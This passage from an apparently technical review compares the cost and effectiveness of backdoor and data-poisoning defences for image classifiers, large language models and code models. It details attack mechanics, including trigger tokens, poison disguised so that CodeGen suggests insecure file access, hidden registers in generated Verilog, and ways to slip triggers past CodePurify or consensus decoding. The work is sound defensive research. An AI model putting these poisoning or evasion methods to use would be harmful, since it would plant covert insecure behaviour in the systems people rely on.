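Classifiers have fewer possible targets, but the search can still grow quickly. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) gives the cost of Neural Cleanse's class-by-class search as

2(K − 1) × N × T × K

back-propagations, where K is the number of classes, N the number of clean images per class and T the number of steps in each search. A back-propagation calculates the gradient for one image, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 needs 50,000 of them.

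If the defender has 10 clean images per class and each search takes 100 steps, the full search needs 180,000 back-propagations (3.6 epochs) for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 19.8 million (396 epochs) for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Ten times as many classes therefore require 110 times as many back-propagations. If the defender fixes the total number of clean images instead of the number per class, the number of back-propagations grows only in proportion to the number of classes, K.

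Sha and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse took 0.997 GPU hours on CIFAR-100, about as long as 160 epochs of their ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Their own method, super-fine-tuning, took 0.147 GPU hours. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, because high rates remove the model's response to the trigger while low rates preserve its accuracy.

Data-level defences can involve the same kind of search. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) describes a filter that trains a model on the suspect data, reconstructs the trigger from that model and uses it to find the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction took 2,775 seconds on average, compared with 3,060 for an ordinary training run. With the first training run and the retraining included, the defence takes about 8,900 seconds, or 2.9 times as long as training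 without a defence. Reconstruction time also grows with the square of the number of classes.

### Paying for every query

Input screening needs little or no preparation, but it adds computation for every input. The method in *SemPurify* (2026) uses an image generator to redraw each input without its trigger. It took 0.51 seconds per image and used 5.8 GB of memory on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, about 7,000 images would take an hour of GPU time, and a million would take 142 hours (about 6 days). Two other methods, SampDetox and DataElixir, took 12 and 15 seconds per image respectively, and DataElixir would need about 177 days for a million images.

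A model needs to be repaired only once, however many people use it. *Patronus* (2025) reports that its repair of BERT took five and a half minutes per epoch and used 15 GB of memory on H800 GPUs. For a service with heavy traffic, even a slow repair will eventually use less computing than screening each input, while someone who runs a model a few hundred times may prefer to screen.

### Filtering the data for a large language model

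Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once, so scanning the corpus with a detector of the same size would take about a third of the computation used for training. A smaller detector needs proportionally less. One with 400 million parameters would need about 2% of the computation used to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a real filter that used even less computation. It removes unwanted knowledge from training data by using a list of blocked terms to flag suspicious documents, then sending only those to a small classifier. The most thorough version took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and a weaker version took 0.61%. Training the classifier accounted for only about 2% of the thorough version's operations.

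However, such a classifier learns from examples of what it should remove, and a defender looking for an unknown trigger has none. The result shows that scanning a corpus can take little computation, but not that such a scan would find a backdoor.

Filters designed to find unknown triggers are harder to scale. Spectral signatures would first need a model trained on the suspect corpus. If that detector were as large as the final model, the scan and the second training run would add the compute of about 1.3 training runs, which few developers could accept for a large model. Deleting tokens one at a time would take far more compute, because a document of 1,680 tokens, the average length of the poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' experiments, needs 1,680 forward passes. With a detector as large as the final model, the scan would take as much compute as about 560 training runs. KillBadCode avoids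 this problem by using a 4-gram model.

### Repairing large language models

Repairing a model takes much less computing than pre-training, which can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) timed nine defences using the 80 GB A100 GPU. The table gives the range of hours that five of them took across six attacks on text classification and chat.

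| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | BEEAR | Information conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 0.72–1.07 | 0.66–0.81 | 0.84–1.33 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.78–1.35 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1.82–3.03 | 0.92–1.31 | 1.39–1.65 | 0.28–0.54 | 1.31–1.55 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 1.83–2.20 | 0.74–1.09 | 0.95–1.21 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.87–1.47 |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 billion | 2.41–3.01 | 1.38–1.62 | 1.39–1.93 | 0.35–0.46 | 1.02–1.53 |

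BEEAR looks for a disturbance inside the model that sets off the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite it. The researchers' own method, in the last column, trains a second model on about 10% of the clean data, using LoRA to save computation, and averages its weights with those of the backdoored model. The paper says this takes less than half an hour longer than the other defences, but for chat on LLaMA-2 it took about an hour longer than BEEAR.

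Repair time rose more slowly than model size. LLaMA-2 has nearly five times as many parameters as GPT2-XL, but fine-tuning it for classification took about three times as long. Memory was a tighter limit for NAD, which keeps two copies of the model, and the researchers had to cut its batch size from 64 to 2.

For each query, the method also uses another language model, GPT-3.5, to generate text that contradicts the backdoored model's likely answer, and adds this text to the user's input. This step takes extra computation but contributes very little to the defence. In one attack on LLaMA-2, averaging the weights lowered the ASR from 100% to 12.5%, and then adding the text lowered it only to 11.3%. A defender could therefore skip the GPT-3.5 queries and keep most of the protection.

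*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method by largely the same team, takes its extra text from a dictionary database instead. Repairing LLaMA-2 took 19 to 34 minutes, and the repaired model took about as long to answer the test queries as other repaired models.

The two papers' timings for the older defences are hard to reconcile. For the same attack on LLaMA-2, the first paper reports 88 minutes for NAD and 86 for fine-pruning, whereas the second reports 174 and 38. Different hardware would have moved both times in the same direction, so the researchers must have used different settings or timed different things. A twofold difference between papers is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

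Some newer repairs take only minutes. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares five repairs of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images.

| Repair | Clean examples | GPU time | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 | 25 minutes | 98.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 0.6% |
| ANP | 500 | 2 hours 36 minutes | 74.2% |
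| CLP | 0 | None (runs on a CPU) | 59.8% |
| OrthoPurify | 64 | 46 seconds | 0% |

OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, fine-tunes the model briefly, identifies directions in the weights that belong to the backdoor and removes them with a single projection. It ran on one RTX 3090 GPU, while fine-tuning, fine-pruning and ANP needed two. The slowest repair left most of the backdoor in place, so a long running time does not mean that a defence is thorough. The table covers only one attack, and fine-pruning worked less well against other attacks and on other models.

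In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) repaired models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in under nine minutes on a single RTX A6000. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors with the same purpose seem to use similar mechanisms inside the model, so removing one weakens the other. In 18 tests on finished models, a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests had an attack success rate of 55% to 93% before the repair and 2% or less afterwards.

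The method needs only 600 examples, but the defender has to know the attacker's purpose. When the planted backdoor had a different purpose from the one the defender assumed, its ASR stayed between 48% and 84%. A defender could repeat the repair for each suspected purpose, which would take nine minutes each time, compared with five hours to search for each target. However, there is no complete list of purposes to check for a model that writes text or code.

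### Running times in the 183-paper survey

Only about 5% of the defence papers in Abad and colleagues' survey report a running time. In their own tests, three defences did not finish within 10 hours: compatibility clustering, which is a filter, and the model-level methods AIBD and PDB. All three produced results on CIFAR-100, so the time-outs probably occurred on ImageNet-1K, which has more than 20 times as many images. Abad and colleagues attribute the time-outs to extensive clustering and repeated optimisation, both of which scale badly. A method that compares every pair of examples makes about 400 times as many comparisons on 20 times as many images.

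Other runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. The 2,798 successful runs took over 170 days of computing in total, or about an hour and a half each. This average leaves out the runs that timed out and two search-based defences, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, so it understates how long the slowest methods take.

Running time can also depend on whether a backdoor is present. Spectral signatures took about as long either way, but some defences ran faster on clean models and others ran slower. Abad and colleagues recommend that papers report the time with and without the defence on identical hardware, which would show directly how much time the defence adds, measured in training runs.

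### Trusted data, tuning and repeated runs

Running times don't include the work of collecting clean data. If an expert needed five minutes to check each of the roughly 2,200 labelled Devign functions in EliBadCode's trusted set, checking them all would take more than 180 hours, while the search takes under an hour. KillBadCode's clean snippets should take less work to collect because they need no labels.

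A defender with less clean data may need more computation for tuning. In Sha and colleagues' tests, super-fine-tuning with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set lowered the ASR of one attack to 4.4%. With 10% and the same maximum learning rate, the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Tripling the maximum rate generally removed the backdoors with 10% of the data, but clean accuracy for this attack fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. In practice, a defender without the trigger might not notice that the lower rate had failed.

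Testing a setting takes much less compute for a repair than for a change to the training procedure. Testing ten settings of a five-epoch repair takes half the compute of one training run, while testing ten values of α in DeCE takes ten full runs. Filters fall in between. A defender who changes the share of examples that spectral signatures removes can reuse the detector and its scores, but has to retrain the final model to see the effect on accuracy.

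Results also vary from run to run. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work next time. Xu and colleagues' comparison with never-poisoned twins used 11 seeds, which means training 22 models for one attack. Applying a five-epoch repair to all 22 adds only about one more training run, so measuring the effect of such a repair takes far more computing than applying it.

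## Defences compared on code models

Most studies of code models test a new defence on their own poisoned models, so clean scores are hard to compare across papers. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues ran five defences on the same three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) and the same four tasks. Activation clustering and KillBadCode filter the training data, and DeCE changes the loss function. CodePurify cleans inputs when the model is used. Unlearning trains the finished model to ignore triggers that EliBadCode's search finds.

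The researchers trained these models on ordinary public datasets without planting backdoors, then tested the defences against natural backdoors, which are trigger-like patterns that chance associations in unpoisoned data can create.

### Natural backdoors

In the Python collection for code search, 9,218 functions (3.7%) contain the name `filename`, and an unusually large share of their descriptions mention "file". CodeBERT learned this association. In one example, renaming the variable `path` to `filename` raised a snippet with a hard-coded secret from sixth to second for the query "Read credentials from file".

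Chen and colleagues used EliBadCode's search to look for such patterns. On defect detection, the triggers it found had an attack success rate (ASR) of 62% to 74% on UniXcoder but only 3% to 10% on CodeT5. On code search, the triggers moved snippets to an average normalised rank (ANR) of 24% to 32%, where 50% would mean no effect. On summarisation and repair, ASR was 1% to 22%. For comparison, they also planted the triggers `rb` and `testo_init` in defect detectors, which had an ASR of nearly 100%.

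Bias in the training data explains part of the effect. Each trigger examined for code search and summarisation contained at least one token with an unusually strong link to the target word. Deleting `filename` from the trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` weakened it, raising the ANR from 31% to 41%, while deleting other tokens generally changed little. But the most biased tokens, used alone, did only slightly better than random ones. Changing the batch size, learning rate and five other training settings made little difference.

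Some of these patterns are hardly backdoors. The trigger that makes CodeBERT output "read" instead of "write" is mostly the word "Read" repeated, and a person might also misjudge a function with such a name. Chen and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear, and they count a feature as a natural backdoor when the model relies on it much more than its meaning justifies.

### What the attack results show

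The table averages the results for the three models.

| Defence | Defect detection (ASR) | Code search (ANR) | Summarisation (ASR) | Repair (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Activation clustering | 21.4% | 32.4% | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| KillBadCode | 36.8% | 33.7% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| DeCE | 42.4% | 34.6% | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| CodePurify | 16.4% | 36.1% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Unlearning | 2.9% | 48.7% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

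These figures are weak evidence of how well the two filters and DeCE would stop a planted backdoor, because all three are designed to keep a model from learning from poisoned examples and this training data had none. Activation clustering also has less to detect with natural triggers, which moved the internal representations in CodeBERT's last layer by an average distance of 2.8, compared with 7.8 for planted triggers.

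Some of the apparent improvements may come from retraining alone. The search tailored its triggers to the undefended models, but the filters and DeCE each produce a new model, on which those triggers may work less well. However, the ASR of CodeBERT's defect detector stayed around 40% when Chen and colleagues retrained it with different settings, so activation clustering's reduction to 23.6% on that model is harder to attribute to retraining.

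Unlearning had an advantage over the other defences because the triggers in the test came from its own search tool. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that the vulnerabilities come from the data rather than the tool, and that a different search strategy also finds effective triggers. However, they did not test the repaired models on triggers from an independent source, which would have settled the question.

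### What the defences did to clean scores

The clean scores are more useful. The models were never poisoned, so any change in these scores shows how a defence affects a model with no planted backdoor, as with the never-poisoned twins in Xu and colleagues' image experiments. The next table gives the average score without a defence and the change in points with each defence.

| Defence | Defect detection (accuracy) | Code search (MRR) | Summarisation (BLEU) | Repair (exact match) |
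|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 82.0 | 19.8 | 15.9 |
| Activation clustering | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| KillBadCode | +2.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| DeCE | +3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| CodePurify | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Unlearning | +0.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Unlearning caused the largest loss in points, on code search, where MRR fell by 2.5 points for CodeBERT, 2.8 for CodeT5 and 4.6 for UniXcoder. Chen and colleagues describe these as "limited fluctuations", but all three models lost more with unlearning than with any other defence. In Sun and colleagues' tests on planted backdoors, the same kind of repair left MRR at 0.81. The triggers may explain the difference. A planted fragment such as `rb` is unrelated to a query, whereas `filename` is a reasonable clue that a function handles files, so a model that learns to ignore it loses useful information.

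On defect detection, unlearning changed accuracy by +1.3, −0.8 and 0 points. The test set has 2,732 functions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these changes could easily be noise.

Activation clustering, a data-level defence, lowered exact match on code repair by 1.8 to 2.4 points, about an eighth of the undefended score. Unlearning lowered the code search score by a smaller fraction, about 4%. Losing clean examples probably matters more for repair than for search, because a repair model has to learn many different edits.

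DeCE barely changed performance on three tasks. Its gain on defect detection comes mostly from CodeT5, whose accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.3%. KillBadCode raised the same model's accuracy to 65.5%, although the only examples it could remove were clean. The undefended CodeT5 model was probably under-trained or the result of an unlucky run, so these gains are weak evidence that either defence improves a model.

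BLEU may understate the harm to summaries. On METEOR, which also credits synonyms, unlearning and CodePurify each lowered the average score of 29.7 by about 2.2 points, while DeCE raised it by 0.2.

### How CodePurify cleans an input

CodePurify assumes that a trigger dominates the model's decision. If somebody hides the trigger, the model's confidence in its answer should change sharply, while hiding any other part of the code should change little. The method works as follows:

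1. Parse the code and list its names and statements.
2. Mask one of them at a time. For a name, mask every occurrence. For a statement, keep keywords such as `return` and mask the rest.
3. Run the model on each masked version and record how far its confidence in the original answer changes.
4. Calculate the entropy of these changes, which measures how evenly they are spread. Low entropy means that one element stands out, so the input is suspicious.
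5. In a suspicious input, let CodeBERT fill in the masked element with the largest change, then run the model on the result.

In an example from *CodePurify*, masking a piece of dead code changed the model's confidence by 0.68 and reversed its answer. Masking the other statements had almost no effect.

The published formula cannot work exactly as described. It converts the changes I_1 to I_k into shares P_i = exp(I_i) / Σ exp(I_j) and calculates H = −Σ P_i log P_i. Each change lies between 0 and 1, so the largest share is at most about 2.7 times the smallest. With ten elements, H always lies between about 2.18 and 2.30, yet the recommended threshold for suspicion is 0.1. The experiments must have used a different scale or a different definition of the threshold.

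The researchers tested CodePurify on backdoors planted with four kinds of name or dead-code trigger, at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Each cell below gives the average ASR, then the clean score (accuracy for the first two tasks and BLEU for repair).

| Task | Model | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 99.9% / 62.5 | 65.5% / 62.6 | 69.4% / 57.4 | 44.2% / 62.3 |
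| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 99.1% / 60.5 | 69.4% / 60.2 | 84.6% / 56.1 | 4.3% / 59.6 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 100% / 96.9 | 100% / 96.5 | 91.0% / 93.3 | 18.0% / 96.6 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 100% / 97.3 | 100% / 97.1 | 80.7% / 93.0 | 16.9% / 95.8 |
| Repair | CodeBERT | 99.5% / 83.3 | 74.9% / 83.3 | 14.6% / 83.0 | 2.4% / 83.1 |
| Repair | CodeT5 | 99.0% / 83.6 | 73.0% / 83.6 | 14.7% / 83.6 | 2.6% / 83.5 |

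CodePurify lowered ASR much more than the two filters and reduced the clean score by at most 1.5 points. Activation clustering lowered CodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection by 5.1 points, more than half of the model's margin over always choosing the larger class. On repair, activation clustering either stopped most attacks almost completely or had almost no effect on them. It lowered ASR to 2% or less in most cases but left it near 98% against randomly varied dead code at a 1% poisoning rate.

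Some of CodeBERT's remaining 44.2% on defect detection is ordinary error. CodeT5's 4.3% is surprisingly low for a model with an accuracy of about 60%. Either CodeT5 classifies most code as defective, or CodeBERT's replacement text causes it to classify functions that way.

The entropy check protects the clean score. When the researchers left it out and cleaned every input, BLEU on repair fell by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5. CodePurify masks one element at a time, so an attacker could try putting two different triggers for the same backdoor in one function. Masking either would leave the other active, and the model's confidence might barely change.

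CodePurify increased the time per input from 0.01 to 0.21 seconds on defect detection and from 0.34 to 0.82 seconds on repair. The relative increase is smaller for repair because the model generates its answer only once or twice, and for the masked versions of the input it only scores the answer it has already generated.

Filtering and retraining took one hour for defect detection and 24 hours for repair. At these speeds, CodePurify takes more total time than filtering and retraining after about 18,000 queries on defect detection and 180,000 on repair. A busy code-review service could reach either number quickly, but the filters would protect it much less than CodePurify.

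### Existing defences on code completion

A code-completion model has no class labels for a filter to sort by, and the output the attacker wants can be a single insecure function call. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) tested several defences on the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open code-generation model. The trigger was text already in the victims' files, such as a licence notice, so the attacker did not need to modify their inputs.

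The attack also keeps the insecure code out of the training data. Suppose the attacker wants the model to suggest `flask.send_file`, which can expose private files, whenever a comment mentions `license.txt`. In each poisoned example, the attacker replaces `txt` with a random token and uses a fixed rule to choose the corresponding token that replaces `file`. The model learns this rule and, when given the real comment, applies it to `txt` and produces `file`.

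The static analysis tool Semgrep detected none of the poisoned code disguised this way. It flagged no files for five of the seven vulnerabilities, and its only matches for the other two came from insecure code already in one of the original files. When the code was not disguised, Semgrep flagged between 40% and nearly all of the poisoned files, depending on the vulnerability.

Spectral signatures did better than in many earlier tests. With a nominal poisoning rate of 2%, removing 2% of the data caught 56% to 66% of the poisoned files in the main attacks, and removing 2.5% to 3.2% caught 80%. Using more than one direction did not help, though it did in Le and colleagues' tests on summarisation.

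Rubel and colleagues did not retrain the model on the filtered data, but their other experiments suggest that some of the backdoors would have survived. The filter caught 56% to 61% of the poison, which would leave a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. At that rate, two of the attacks made 64% and 65% of completions insecure, respectively, compared with 66% and 68% at the full rate. Even at 0.2%, one of them succeeded 32% of the time. A filter that catches 80% of the poison might therefore still leave a working backdoor.

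Filters based on perplexity mostly failed. Rubel and colleagues ranked files by how badly a clean model predicted them, but removing the worst 2% caught at most about 3% of the poisoned files, because a few odd tokens hardly affect the score of a long file. They also tried a filter for files that the poisoned model predicted unusually well, but it mainly found near-duplicates. When the attacker avoided duplicates, the share of poisoned files it caught fell to 1%.

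The researchers did not test KillBadCode. It would probably perform poorly, because the attacker's random tokens differ between examples and the rest of the trigger is an ordinary comment.

Fine-pruning was the only defence that worked well. Rubel and colleagues used 20,000 clean files to choose 4% of the neurons to prune, and fine-tuned the model on 3 GB of clean code. The table gives the share of completions that were insecure when the trigger was present.

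| Insecure completion | How the attacker linked trigger and completion | Before | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Shared token | 66% | 12% |
| Weak password hashing | Shared token | 68% | 15% |
| Path traversal | Learned rule | 64% | 7% |
| Weak encryption mode | Learned rule | 57% | 7% |
| No certificate check | Learned rule | 17% | 4% |
| Unsafe file loading | Learned rule | 41% | 1% |

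For most of these attacks, the remaining share was about the same with and without the trigger, so the backdoor was largely gone. The exception was weak password hashing, which the model suggested in 15% of completions with the trigger and almost never without it.

Clean performance did not drop. Average perplexity on ordinary code improved slightly, from 3.52 to 3.49, and the model still solved between 5% and 6% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt. With such a weak model, however, a real loss could easily fail to show up on HumanEval.

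The repair needed as much clean code as the original fine-tuning, so it took about as much computation again. A defender with 3 GB of trustworthy code could have fine-tuned the original model on it and avoided the poison. The experiment also lacks a comparison with fine-tuning alone, so it does not show whether pruning the neurons made any difference.

### Semantic Consensus Decoding

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* describes a defence for people who use somebody else's Verilog generator and cannot retrain it. The attacker makes the model add a hidden register that copies a circuit's input. The register does not affect the circuit's function, so the design passes its tests, and nobody can remove it once the chip has been made. The triggers are the rare token "cf", the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security" in a phrase such as "security Verilog module".

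The defence assumes that attackers prefer to hide triggers in words that do not affect what the circuit does. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters rewrites the request to keep only the functional requirements. "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter", for example, becomes "8-bit synchronous counter". The generator then processes both versions and combines the raw scores that each gives to the possible next tokens:

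combined = short + w × (full − short), where w = exp(−βD).

Here "full" and "short" are the scores from the original and shortened requests. D is the root-mean-square difference between them over the whole vocabulary, and β is normally 1.5. If D is 0.1, w is 0.86 and the original request dominates. If D is 2, w is 0.05 and the removed words have almost no effect.

The paper includes a proof that no trigger can shift the combined scores by more than 1/(βe), or about 0.25. The proof assumes that D is about as large as the shift itself. This assumption fails when the trigger affects only one token, because D averages over the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a shift of 10 in one score gives a D of only 0.056 and a w of 0.92, so a shift of about 9.2 remains. The evidence that the defence works in practice therefore comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

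Those experiments used 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. On VerilogEval, a set of 156 design tasks, the average ASR fell from 89% to 2.2%. On the smaller ResBench, it fell from 93% to 1.4% in the main results, but the analysis of β gives 2.6% for the default setting. The main figures for CodeLlama match those for β = 2.5, which explains the difference. Rewriting requests with GPT-5 left an average ASR of 24% on VerilogEval. For the "security" trigger, the ASR was around 50%, because GPT-5 tended to replace the word with a synonym such as "secure".

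The evidence on clean quality is weaker. The paper presents its results as a test on clean inputs, but the defended models received prompts with triggers, while the models they were compared with had clean training and clean prompts. With the defence, 42.5% of DeepSeek-Coder's designs and 44.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder's passed their tests at the first attempt, against 42.3% and 41.7% for the clean models.

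CodeLlama appears to gain 8.9 points, from 35.3% to 44.2%, but its percentages fit totals of 132 and 84 tasks rather than 156. Some tasks seem to be missing from its defended results, and if those were the harder ones, the gain may not be real.

Shortening a request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 GPU. The generator then processes two requests for every token it writes. Without optimisation, this would roughly double its work. The optimised version takes about 1.5 seconds for 512 tokens, but the paper gives no time for the undefended model. The defender also needs scores for every possible next token, which a closed service may not provide.

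An attacker could hide the trigger in a functional requirement, such as special handling for one input value, and the shortened request would still contain it. An extreme alternative tested in the study uses the circuit's list of inputs and outputs instead of the written request. At β = 1.5, it removed the backdoor completely but lowered the pass rate from 45.9% to 17.1%.

### GUARD and poisoned reasoning steps

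Some code generators follow a plan that a smaller model writes for them. An attacker who poisons the smaller model can insert a mistake into the plan without touching the code generator. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a data-level defence against this. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, checks whether each plan in the training data solves its problem and looks for odd formatting that might be a trigger. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the suspicious plans, guided by three similar examples that passed the check.

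The SABER attack uses bold type as its trigger and changes an operator in the plan. With 6% of the training data poisoned, the GUARD defence lowered SABER's attack success rate (ASR) from 81% to 19% on plans for HumanEval problems and from 73% to 36% on OpenEval, another set of programming problems. BLEU for the plans fell by 1.9 points on HumanEval and 3.1 points on OpenEval.

DeCE did much worse here than in its own paper. It left ASR between 38% and 76%, and BLEU fell from 46–49 to about 16. ASR may have stayed high because a wrong operator in an otherwise sensible plan is too plausible for DeCE to suppress.

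The collapse in BLEU is harder to explain. METEOR, which penalises missing reference text more than added text, fell much less, from about 38 to 32, so the plans may have contained the right steps along with a lot of extra text. Poorly chosen settings could also be responsible, but Jin and colleagues do not report theirs. In either case, DeCE's near-neutral effect in the five-defence comparison does not hold for every task.

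The test sets contain 164 and 178 problems, but the reported ASRs are all multiples of 1/21 or 1/22, so they probably come from about 20 problems each. The same is true of the ASRs for the code that the generators wrote from the plans. With GUARD, the success rate of one DeepSeek-Coder model on HumanEval rose from 57% to 67%, which would be a difference of two problems.

The paper gives no running times. The defence makes at least one call to DeepSeek-R1 per training example, or at least 9,000 calls in total. This approach is manageable for a small dataset but not for a large collection of public code.

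### From CodeBERT to larger generators

Attacks can succeed more often on larger models. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* tested Qwen2.5-Coder without a defence and found that the average ASR rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. Results for code completion were mixed. Rubel and colleagues found that as model size increased from 350 million to 6 billion parameters, the share of insecure file-handling suggestions rose from 64% to 73%, while the share of unsafe file loading fell from 41% to 12%. They had designed the poison using the smallest model's token representations, which may have made the attack more effective on that model.

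Natural backdoors also appear in larger models. Their average ASR on summarisation was 5.4% for StarCoder-1B and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, about the same as the 5.8% for CodeBERT. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and searched it for triggers. One of the three triggers they tried on GPT-3.5 itself worked, with an ASR of 12%.

There is much less evidence for the defences. Semantic Consensus Decoding kept the average ASR between 3% and 5% on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but only for Verilog and for triggers outside the functional requirements. Rubel and colleagues' results for spectral signatures and fine-pruning come from a 350-million-parameter model. The five-defence comparison used models of roughly CodeBERT's size, and the losses it reports in MRR and classification accuracy do not show what share of generated programs would stop working.

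CodePurify is also harder to use with current coding assistants, which may read many files before they write anything. It runs the model once for every name and statement in the input. A function with 30 of these elements needs 30 runs, while a project with 10,000 would need 10,000, each on a much longer input.
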